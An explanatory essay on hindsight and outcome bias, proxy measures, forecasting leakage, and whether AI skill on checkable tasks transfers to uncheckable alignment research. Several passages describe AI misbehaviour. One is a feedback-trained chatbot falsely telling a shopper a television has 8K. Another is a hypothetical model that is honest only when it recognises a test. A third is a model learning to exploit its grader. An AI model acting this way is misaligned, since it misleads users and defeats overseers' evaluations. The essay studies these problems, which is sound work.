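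Students who read only an account of the conflict between the British and the Gurkas gave the British a 34% chance of victory and the Gurkas 21%. Those who also read that the British had won gave the British a 57% chance, and those who read that the Gurkas had won gave the Gurkas 38%. Across Fischhoff's six versions of the experiment, each of the 24 reported outcomes seemed more likely to the people who believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

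The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one version, students who thought the British had won rated its relevance 5.8 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkas had won rated it 4.1. A panel that reconstructs its reasons after a project fails will probably also remember the warning signs as more prominent than they were.

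Asking people to ignore the outcome doesn't remove hindsight bias. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened, and they still overestimated what they would have known. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of the 1975 work, with 890 people, and two failures. But researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings over fifty years, so the failures cast more doubt on the size of the effect in these stories than on its existence.

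Recording the reasons for a judgment at the time is even more important than recording the probability. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) traced how research ideas changed during a project. They point out that old code and experiment logs can confirm the order of events, but nothing can confirm the researchers' stated reasons for each step, and people have limited access to their own past reasoning.

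Setting the outcome and the date in advance stops the judge from choosing a flattering definition of success later. Otherwise, a panel that called a project promising could cite its publications if the product failed, or say that success was still on its way. The assessor is blind to the prediction because outcomes often need interpretation, and someone who knows the prediction may interpret them to fit it, as the therapy staff probably did in the 1941 study of electroshock.

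Scoring many cases together protects against outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when told that the man survived and −0.05 when told that he died. Across all matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

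The students had all the relevant information the physician had, so the patient's death told them nothing about the quality of the decision. Participants Baron and Hershey asked agreed that outcomes shouldn't count, but let them count anyway. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people online and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

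Outcomes deserve some weight when the decision maker may have known things that the assessor doesn't. If a surgeon examined the patient and we didn't, a death is some evidence that the surgeon overlooked a danger. Outcomes can also show, over a series of similar decisions, that a stated probability was wrong. One death after an operation with a stated risk of 8% is very little evidence against that figure. But if the true risk were 8%, 20 or more of a surgeon's 100 patients would die only about one time in 9,000, so if that many die, either these patients were unusually ill or the 8% doesn't apply to this surgeon.

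### Testing a proxy outcome

Some outcomes arrive too late to be useful for checking judgments. If a medical charity wants to fund research that changes treatment within ten years, it can't wait ten years to find out whether its panel chooses well. It may instead use a proxy outcome, an earlier measure that stands in for the outcome that matters, such as how often other researchers have cited the project after two years.

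A proxy can mislead even if it's related to both the judgment and the final outcome. Suppose the panel's ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with early citations, and early citations have a correlation of 0.6 with changes in treatment. It seems to follow that the panel can predict changes in treatment, but it doesn't. If a is the first correlation and b the second, the correlation between the ratings and the final outcome can lie anywhere in this range:

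a·b ± √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²)

If a panel's ratings correlate at 0.6 with early citations, and early citations correlate at 0.6 with benefit to patients, the correlation between the ratings and patient benefit could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. The panel may be good at spotting fashionable topics, which attract early citations but seldom help patients. The correlation between ratings and benefit is certain to be positive only if the squares of the other two correlations add up to more than 1. If those two are equal, each must be above about 0.71.

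The charity therefore has to test the proxy before relying on it. It can look up the early citations and eventual effects on treatment of projects from fifteen years ago, and measure how well the ratings, citations and effects match. If it wants to compare two kinds of project, it should check each kind separately, since the proxy may favor one. It should also keep following some new projects for the full ten years, because researchers who learn that early citations bring funding will find ways to get cited more.

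### Research ideas before and after execution

When funders choose among proposals, they rely on experts' opinions of the ideas to predict how the research will turn out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how accurate such predictions are in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. In an earlier study, the same team had asked experts to rate research ideas about language models without telling them which ideas came from other researchers and which came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The experts scored the AI ideas higher.

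For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. Each chose a topic and received a random idea on it, without learning its source. There were 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper, and 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, scored the results. Si and colleagues had registered their design and hypotheses in advance. The average scores, from 1 to 10, were:

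| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Overall scores fell by 1.98 for the AI ideas and 0.63 for the human ones, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.004). The AI ideas started about 0.8 points ahead and finished about 0.6 behind, so their early lead was a poor guide to what happened when people tried them. The study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better, because the final gap could easily be due to chance if each idea counts as one data point.

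The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and asked whether it would be interesting if it did. Afterwards they could see whether it had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that almost nobody had raised about the proposals. Some AI ideas had also benefited from ambitious plans. Six proposed having people, such as experts or native speakers, evaluate the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusion.

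Within each group, the scores before execution hardly predicted the scores after it. The correlation between the two overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. These estimates are very rough because there were so few ideas, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3 for AI ideas and from −0.3 to 0.6 for human ones. Noise in the reviewers' scores would also push the correlations toward zero. The experts may therefore have some ability to pick good ideas, but this study found no sign of it.

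The later scores are also provisional. They are reviewers' opinions of a four-page paper, formed within months, and a reviewer may mark down a good idea because of a weak experiment. Of the 66 people who signed up, 23 dropped out, though only one did so because of the idea. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from a model far weaker than current ones, so the results are weak evidence about the ideas that AI produces now. They are more informative about the reviewers, and completed projects like these could also help test whether a reviewer's skill carries over to ideas that nobody has tried.

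Li and Chen found something similar on a smaller scale. They gave a judge 26 pairs of texts, each with an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. The judge rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and giving the judge access to related literature didn't prevent this. Some of those ten rewrites may have been better ideas, but a judge who sees only the text can't tell whether the idea has improved or just its description.

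### Feedback on a simulated outcome

Companies commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a chatbot's replies and training makes the kinds they prefer more common. This works badly when the value of a reply depends on what happens later. A shopper who rates a chatbot's advice right after getting it is predicting whether the purchase will turn out well, based mostly on information the chatbot just supplied. Training then rewards the chatbot for raising the shopper's expectations, whether or not the product can meet them.

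In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation as a remedy. After the conversation, the shopper decides what to buy. An AI model then simulates the result, such as the television lacking a feature the shopper needed, and the shopper gives feedback only after seeing it. Misleading the shopper no longer improves the rating if the simulation shows that the purchase was disappointing.

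In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback estimate these values:

Foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

Hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from P(s)

- s is the state of the world, such as which features the television really has.
- z is the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what they buy.
- U is the benefit they eventually get.
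- b is the shopper's belief about the world, which depends on z.
- P is the simulator's belief, which it forms without seeing the conversation.

The conversation affects foresight value by changing both what the shopper buys and what they believe about it, but can affect hindsight value only by changing what they buy.

Suppose a cheap television has a 20% chance of having 8K resolution, and a shopper who buys it gains 1 if it does and loses 1 if it doesn't. An honest chatbot says that the resolution isn't specified, so the shopper buys nothing and gets 0. A dishonest chatbot says that the television has 8K, and the shopper, now 95% sure, buys it. The foresight value of the dishonest reply uses the shopper's belief and is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90, which is better than the honest reply's 0. Its hindsight value uses the actual 20% chance and is 0.20 − 0.80, or −0.60, which is worse than 0.

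Liang and colleagues tried this in a simulated shop. A chatbot had access to the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The customer needed one particular feature and in some versions also wanted the lowest price. Buying a product without the feature scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, calculated as the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the customer and the outcomes.

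When a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, was trained on immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their benefit fell to −0.71. When it was trained with simulated hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and benefit was 0.18. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended one for $1,010 and claimed it had 8K, though its resolution wasn't specified. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one for $1,438 that did have 8K.

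The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with chatbots trained in these two ways, this time based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service after making their choice. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, which counted as regret:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
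|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the two chatbots were nearly identical, so a company that looked only at those would have seen no reason to prefer the better one. Training had made these ratings a less informative proxy for the customers' benefit. The first rating was related to the actual benefit among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship among people who used the other one (p = 0.47). A company might therefore find that satisfaction is a good proxy when it tests one chatbot, then ruin that proxy by training the next chatbot to maximize satisfaction.

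The participants weren't spending their own money, and the researchers assigned their requirements, so real shoppers might have asked more careful questions. But the participants saw whether the product actually met the requirement, not a simulated outcome, so the comparison is good evidence that training on simulated outcomes helped people on this task.

### Can an AI simulate its own consequences?

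Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator need not be a better model than the chatbot. Any errors it makes about the world don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, they reason, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting its answers. They tested this by having Llama-2-7B simulate the outcomes of its own advice. The customers' benefit was 0.12, slightly below the 0.18 with the large simulator and far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

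This supports the claim for a task that is easy to simulate, since the outcome depended on whether a listed product had a listed feature. The argument is weaker where outcomes are harder to predict. If the simulator wrongly predicts that an investment is safe, customers who buy it will see a good simulated outcome and give the chatbot a high rating. Over thousands of conversations, training can make the chatbot recommend whatever the simulator overrates, even if it never lies. A chatbot that simulates the consequences of its own advice will probably share the simulator's mistakes from the start, so both will predict good outcomes from bad advice that it gives sincerely.

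Hindsight can also miss a mistake when it covers only the chosen option, a case of selective feedback. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had one for $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot described a $950 model as the only suitable option. The customer bought it and would have seen that it had adjustable racks. The simulation covered only the model the customer bought, so it did not reveal the cheaper one.

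It may also stop too early. Liang and colleagues calculated how much this matters if each step further into the future counts for a fraction γ of the one before. When the benefit at each step lies between 0 and 1, stopping after N steps can change the estimated difference between two chatbots by at most:

γ^(N + 1) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the total benefit can reach 100. Stopping after 100 steps leaves a possible error of 36, while stopping after 500 leaves less than 1. Ending a long enough simulation early therefore adds almost no error, provided the simulator is accurate at every step.

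A simulator can't reveal a fact that doesn't follow from the information it has. It can predict that a customer who needs 8K will be unhappy with a 4K television, but not whether a new drug damages the liver after five years if nobody has taken it for that long. The experts who read the AI research ideas had a similar problem, because they had to imagine the experiments and often imagined them succeeding. Simulated outcomes can improve training, but they can't validate the simulator or the chatbot. Liang and colleagues still needed the true product features to show that their method worked.

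### Training on questions that have since resolved

Researchers can score a model's forecasts immediately by asking about past events that its training data doesn't cover. For example, a model whose training data ends in 2024 can forecast events from 2025. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B this way on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about the news. The model saw only articles from before a certain date and gave a probability for each question. A separate model read later articles and decided what had happened without seeing the forecast, much as the blind assessor does when an organization checks a panel. The researchers then rewarded the forecasting model using a proper scoring rule, which favors honest probabilities.

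On 293 questions from Metaculus, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. Before training, the model did barely better than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25. A model seven times as large scored 0.211. Part of the gain came from better calibration, as the average calibration error fell from 22 percentage points to 10.

Such training risks building outcome bias into the model. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes that a lucky guess can earn a reward while a well-supported forecast goes unrewarded. Over thousands of questions, the effect of luck on the forecasts should mostly average out, for the same reason Baron and Hershey allow outcomes to count over a series of decisions. But the model's written reasoning may not improve along with its forecasts. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting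 and Prediction*, warn that training may favor explanations that fit the known answer over ones the evidence supported at the time. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts toward 0% or 100%, probably because the model has stopped weighing the evidence.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the role of luck by asking open questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. A forecaster who reasons badly still gets a yes-or-no question right about half the time, but rarely comes up with the right name. Language models wrote the questions from about 248,000 news articles, and about 52,000 remained after filtering.

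When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the model became badly overconfident. When they used only a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, because a correct guess made with low confidence received almost no reward. Combining the Brier score with a reward for correct answers reduced this to about 4% and gave the best results. The final model had 8 billion parameters, but on 302 new questions it had a better Brier score than an open model with 120 billion. It also became better calibrated on tests of knowledge and science that did not involve forecasting.

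### When the answer leaks

These methods depend on the model not having access to the answer. Over 40% of the questions Chandak and colleagues selected contained the answer, even though the instructions forbade it. Training a model on unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question, but training helped once the researchers removed the leaked answers.

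Other leaks are harder to spot. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question appears in a 2025 test of resolved questions, the answer must be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one set and 10% in another could be answered this way.

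Search engines also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for Wuhan and asked for pages from before December 2018, a year before the pandemic. The results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only later. Even if every page is old, the ranking can reveal later events because the search engine ranks old pages using data collected since.

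A model's original training data may also include the outcome. Telling the model to ignore that information doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably identify which information dates from after the question. Fischhoff's students had similar difficulty when he asked them to ignore an outcome they had just read.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can make a forecast score much better than it should. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, suppose that leaked knowledge moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its leak-free value to the truth. The error is then 1 − w times as large, and because the Brier score squares errors, the score falls to (1 − w)² times its leak-free value. If the leak-free forecast is 40% and the event happens, the score is 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth,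 to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09, three quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0.

The usual check for leakage, where answers appear in a model's training data, is whether the model does better on events from before that data ends than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie applied a version of this check to five leading models, using only questions that resolved after their training data ended, so the data could not have contained the answers. Four of the five still failed. Models have more information about the months just before their training data ends, so they forecast the near future better than the more distant future and can fail the check without any leakage.

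A second model can help separate the effect of leakage from other causes of a score difference. Suppose the model under test has a Brier score of 0.15 on older questions, whose answers it may have seen, and 0.20 on newer ones, whose answers it can't have seen. A comparison model that could not have seen the answers to either set scores 0.19 and 0.21. Its score worsened by 0.02 for reasons other than leakage, while the tested model's worsened by 0.05. The extra 0.03 is the estimated effect of leakage, so the tested model's corrected score on the older questions is 0.18. This works only if both models' scores would have changed by the same amount without leakage, which researchers can't fully verify.

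The safest way to avoid leaks is to use questions that nobody can answer yet. In *FutureWorld* (2026), AI agents forecast events and receive their reward once the outcomes are known. The agents' forecasts improved over eight days of training, but they could learn only from questions that resolved in that time, so this method provides no feedback on forecasts about the next decade.

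## Deciding whether skill on checkable cases carries over to uncheckable ones

A forecaster may have an excellent record on questions that resolve within months but no record on questions about the next decade. Anyone who trusts her about the next decade is inferring that her skill on the short-term questions carries over. People make the same inference when they trust a physician about patients who never came back, or an AI system about research that nobody can check.

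Skill on checkable cases carries over to uncheckable ones only if the same cues matter in both, those cues are related to the outcome in the same way, and the checkable cases were not the easy ones.

Suppose a reviewer judges whether the conclusions of scientific papers are correct, and her record comes from papers whose experiments other teams have repeated. Among these, careful writing has a correlation of 0.6 with being correct and good controls have a correlation of 0.3, and the two cues are unrelated to each other. She has learned to give writing twice the weight of controls, so her accuracy is:

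(2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3) / √(2² + 1²) = 0.67

She then starts reviewing papers by an AI system that writes carefully whether or not its results hold up. If the correlation with being correct is now only 0.1 for careful writing and 0.6 for controls, her accuracy falls to 0.36, although someone who weighted the two correctly could reach 0.61. If the correlation for writing is instead −0.3, so that careful writing is a sign of error, her accuracy falls to zero. Neither problem can be detected from her good record on earlier papers.

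Other teams also don't choose at random which experiments to repeat. They favor cheap, quick ones, whose results may be easier to judge. If they have repeated 60 of 100 experiments and the reviewer was right about 54, her record is 90%, but she could be right about anywhere from 54 to 94 of the full 100. She can narrow this range by sorting the 60 by how hard they were to settle. If she was right about 95% of those that a single repeat settled, but only 70% of those that took years of argument, 70% is the better guide to the other 40, though even that may be too high.

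### What carries over in people

Specialized expertise mostly doesn't transfer outside the setting where people acquired it. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than novices do, but in the classic experiment they lost this advantage when the pieces were placed randomly. Larrick and Feiler list the lack of transfer between domains as one of the main findings of research on expertise. They mention that an expert money manager may know to cut losses on investments but not in relationships.

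Skill can fail to carry over even within one job. In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein and colleagues found that a physician's performance on one diagnostic problem poorly predicted performance on the next. Correlations between cases in such studies are typically 0.1 to 0.3, partly because a single case is a noisy measure. If the correlation between any two cases is 0.2, a physician's average over 20 varied cases would have a correlation of 0.83 with the average over another 20 of the same mix. A record on many different kinds of case is therefore a much better basis for trust than a brilliant performance on a few, though it is evidence only about similar mixes of cases.

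Experts may not notice when a question falls outside their expertise. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which information technology professionals estimated quantities in their own field more accurately than undergraduates did, but were no better at judging the limits of their knowledge. When both groups gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true value, fewer than half of each group's ranges did.

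General methods of reasoning carry over better. In experiments by Richard Nisbett and colleagues, brief training in the law of large numbers improved people's statistical reasoning about various everyday decisions. Training in cost–benefit reasoning, such as ignoring money already spent, still helped a month later and in a different context.

Calibration carries over to some tasks but not others. In 1980 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people detailed feedback over 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments each. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and it carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Similarly, the St. Louis weather forecasters were well calibrated about rain at a gauge but not about rain anywhere in the city.

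Forecasting skill also carries over in part. In Tetlock's tournament, people who were accurate one year tended to be accurate the next, even though the questions had changed and covered many subjects. But superforecasters as a group badly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. Starting from base rates helps with almost any question, but a forecaster can't learn from them which signs matter in a particular field. Larrick and Feiler suspect the same is true of decision making in general. Someone trained in it can structure an unfamiliar problem and look for representative evidence, but needs a specialist to judge how much weight each piece of evidence deserves.

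### Training on a stand-in for the real task

AI developers face this problem when they want a system to do work they can't grade. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines it for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. Much of this research consists of fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which competent people may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can tell whether a picture contains a bus, for example, even if they can't state the rule they use. The paper focuses on tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, because training a system on human approval of such work would teach it to make the mistakes that people miss.

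When people can't grade a task, developers can train an AI system on a related task that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues call the related task a training proxy and the intended one the true task. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether an AI model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations. Developers can grade the predictions by running the evaluations, and the two tasks look alike. An agent that predicts well may have learned what makes models lie, which the designer of a new experiment needs to know.

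The answers cover only what models do during evaluations. Suppose a model tells the truth whenever it recognizes a test and lies when it doesn't. An agent could predict every result correctly without learning anything about the lies, so its predictions would be no better a guide to honesty than the evaluations themselves. The experiments it designed might also miss the lies.

To find out whether the agent has learned the true task, developers would have to score the experiments it designs. That would require knowing which models are really honest, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need the experiments. Developers therefore can't directly measure whether skill transfers to a task that nobody can score.

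Developers could in principle release a model and see whether it lies. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to obtain. The most direct test, letting the system act in the world with full effect, is also the most dangerous.

A safer option is to train a small model to lie about something specific, then check whether the agent's experiment catches the lie. Researchers call such a model a model organism. The developers can score the experiment because they planted the lie themselves. But planted lies may differ from lies that a model picks up by itself, so the developers still have to extrapolate from one kind to the other, though perhaps less far.

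The agent may well learn to design excellent experiments, but we can't tell from its score on the proxy whether it has. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to validate a proxy: understand generalization well enough to predict when a skill will carry over, or find better ways to evaluate the true task. The skill also has to carry over from training to actual use, but this worries them less because developers can keep training the system on data from its use. If nobody can catch the agent's errors, they could end up in an overall assessment of whether a new AI system is safe.

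### Does a wider range of checkable tasks help?

Many people in the field expect the skill to carry over if the training is broad enough. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for this by analogy with early language models in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did poorly at predicting other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on a broad scrape of the web and began to do things that nobody had trained it for, such as roughly continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices.

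Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going the same way, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. The aim is to include enough variety that the model generalizes, rather than to cover every skill, and he says Anthropic already sees substantial generalization from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. One plausible mechanism is that a model that has learned to notice its own errors in thousands of different problems may also notice them in an essay or a research plan. Amodei still has a little doubt about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

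Bowkis and colleagues reply that models' progress on fuzzy tasks such as writing is weak evidence for this view. People can judge writing fairly reliably, so models may have improved because developers trained them on human feedback about writing, not because skill carried over from mathematics.

Controlled experiments can separate these explanations. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available models that did well at mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains had not carried over to other subjects. They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, using two methods. When the model learned by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers, its average on four tests of conversation, common sense, following instructions and similar skills rose from 45.7 to 53.2. When it learned to imitate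 a stronger model's solutions, its average fell to 29.0 or 21.1, depending on the style of the solutions.

The training method matters as much as the subject, and training in mathematics can improve other skills. The experiment is good evidence that skill transfers between subjects, but all the tests had known answers, so it doesn't show whether skill transfers to tasks without an answer key.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, came closer to that question. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on different kinds of request, with different rewards. A verifier checked final answers, while a reward model, which had learned from human preferences, scored whole responses. Another language model then judged how often the trained model's replies to open-ended requests beat those of a reference model. The scores, in percent, were:

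| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| 5,000 mathematics problems, verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| 5,000 questions from many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| 230,000 questions from many subjects, verifier | 77.0 | 30.3 | 65.0 |
| 5,000 chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

These results partly support both sides. Training on mathematics alone achieved 45% of the gain from chat training on one chat test and 71% on the other. But widening the range of subjects added only a few points, and a model that another team had trained on 46 times as many questions did no better. The model trained on chat nearly matched the others at mathematics without ever seeing a reference answer, so skill carried over more easily in that direction.

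Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found a similar gap. Models trained mainly on mathematics scored 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing than models rewarded for responses that people would prefer. Different teams trained these models using different methods, so the comparison is less exact than Yin's.

Amodei could fairly answer that these models are tiny by current standards, and that GPT-1 would have been a poor guide to GPT-2. Questions with a short final answer are also a narrow range of tasks, however many subjects they cover. The chat scores come from a language model, whose preferences may resemble what the reward model taught the chat-trained model to produce. And because people can judge chat fairly well, even complete transfer from mathematics to chat would not show what happens on tasks where human judgment is unreliable.

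Another approach is to turn fuzzy tasks into checkable ones. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) recast open-ended requests as multiple-choice questions and beat ordinary training on human preferences by 2.6 and 3.29 points on average for two models. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained models to judge and propose research ideas using the scientific community's response to earlier work. In both cases, the training signal can only be as good as the preferences behind it. A model may learn which ideas become popular, and the medical charity's problem with early citations shows how much popularity can differ from value.

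The most impressive result for the optimists comes from Jaffe and Sherburn (2026). *TasteVal* tested skill at designing experiments, which people often cite as something that will be hard for models to learn. On eight AI research tasks, a model or a human expert proposed experiments, a separate AI agent ran them, and the proposer used the results to plan the next ones. To reach the same score, the best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Twenty-four experts took part, and at least two attempted each task.

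Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that were easy to verify and gave quick feedback. A hidden test scored the final product of each task, and the proposer received a closely related score after every experiment. The result therefore shows that a model can design experiments very well when it gets feedback on whether they are working, but an experiment on honesty offers no such score. The result also doesn't show how the model acquired the skill, since its developer may have trained it on similar tasks.

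Progress has been slower where feedback is poor. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite focusing on them for much of 2025. Their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had answers didn't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so methods that improve reasoning didn't help.

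Leike is nevertheless optimistic, because he thinks automated researchers may not need much skill at fuzzy tasks. In several areas of alignment research, people have found ways to measure progress. Models could also make up for poor taste by trying many ideas, including ones that a researcher with better taste would skip, then repeating the most interesting experiments to check the results. This would help less if the measure of progress were wrong, because repeating an experiment would give the same wrong answer.

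### Two test beds

Nobody can score the true task, but researchers can study transfer on similar tasks that have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of these tasks.

One way to test whether skill carries over is to use tasks that an expert can check and a novice can't. For example, a novice might review proofs or medical diagnoses with help from an AI system. The novice represents humanity facing work it doesn't understand, and the expert provides the correct answers. Researchers could train a model only on cases that novices can grade, then ask experts to score its work on the rest.

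*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) reports a version of this with AI models in both roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for alignment experiments, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 played the expert. When Haiku trained on grades from a copy of itself, the expert's scores rose at first and later began to fall, but the copy's grades gave no sign of a problem. At its best point, this training achieved 39% of the improvement from training on the expert's grades throughout. When the researchers repeatedly retrained the grader on new feedback from the expert, they got all of the improvement with about a tenth as many expert grades.

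A stand-in for the expert can be useful at first, then stop being useful as the model learns to exploit it. Ye and Benton could see when this happened only because they had an expert to consult. On a task that no expert can judge, the scores would have kept rising and nobody would have known when to stop. Even in this case, the expert was a model giving its opinion of written plans, not a record of how the experiments turned out.

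Success in matching human experts' answers would be good evidence that a method can bridge a gap between novices and experts. It wouldn't show that the method works where experts are wrong too, because the test counts the experts' mistakes as correct answers. Suppose experts are right about 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and novices with AI help agree with them on 95%. The novices' true accuracy is between 85% and 95%. If experts are right about only half of a harder set, the same agreement would put the novices' accuracy between 45% and 55%, which is close to chance.

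The other test bed is research completed after the model's training data ends, which the model has therefore not seen. Researchers could give an agent the documents, meeting notes and code from partway through a project, then compare how well it and human researchers continue the work. They could also train several agents on different proxies and see which does best on the finished projects. The research ideas that Si and colleagues had people carry out could serve as a small example.

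With completed research, the correct answer can come from what happened instead of from an expert's opinion, so this test, unlike the other test bed, can include questions that experts got wrong beforehand. If training on one proxy reliably produced better judgments about unfinished projects than training on another, developers would have a reason to prefer the first proxy.

But finished projects are a biased sample, because a question with a settled answer is probably easier than one that is still open. Some published answers are also wrong, and others may have leaked into the training data. Good cases are scarce too, and distinguishing an agent that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time would require each to answer about 350 separate questions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models whose training data ends earlier, so that more research is unseen. Researchers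 would then have to assume that whatever holds for a weak model also holds for a strong one. In the honesty example, this could easily be false, because a weak model may not recognize a test when a strong one would.

Researchers can learn more from either test bed if they sort the cases by difficulty, as the reviewer did with her papers. If an agent trained on a proxy does well on easy cases but steadily worse as cases get harder for experts to settle, there is little reason to trust it on cases nobody can settle. If its accuracy holds up across the range, it is more reasonable to trust it a little beyond that range. Testing many proxies this way would take a lot of work, but Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that much of the experimental side of alignment research resembles normal science, which people are fairly good at evaluating. AI systems could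 do much of the testing while people can still check it.

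## Which AI oversight tasks give their judges feedback

People can check some AI work within seconds, some only after years and some perhaps never. The table applies the earlier questions about feedback to six oversight tasks in which someone has to judge an AI system or its output before the outcome is known.

| Task | Outcome | Delay | Who sees it | Cases never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a formal proof | A proof checker accepts or rejects every step | Seconds to hours | Anyone who runs the checker | Almost none |
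| Checking code that has tests | The tests pass or fail | Minutes | The programmer | Bugs that no test covers |
| Reviewing code for maintainability | How much work later changes take | Months to years | Whoever changes the code later, often not the reviewer | Rejected versions, and code that nobody changes again |
| Checking medical advice | The patient's health | Hours to decades | The patient, and perhaps another doctor | Patients who don't come back, and how they would have fared on other advice |
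| Judging research ideas | Whether the idea works when someone tries it | Months to years | The researchers who try it, and their readers | Ideas that nobody tries |
| Judging whether a model is safe to release | Whether it causes serious harm in use | Days to years | The developer, users or victims, and possibly nobody | Withheld models, and harm that nobody notices or traces to the model |

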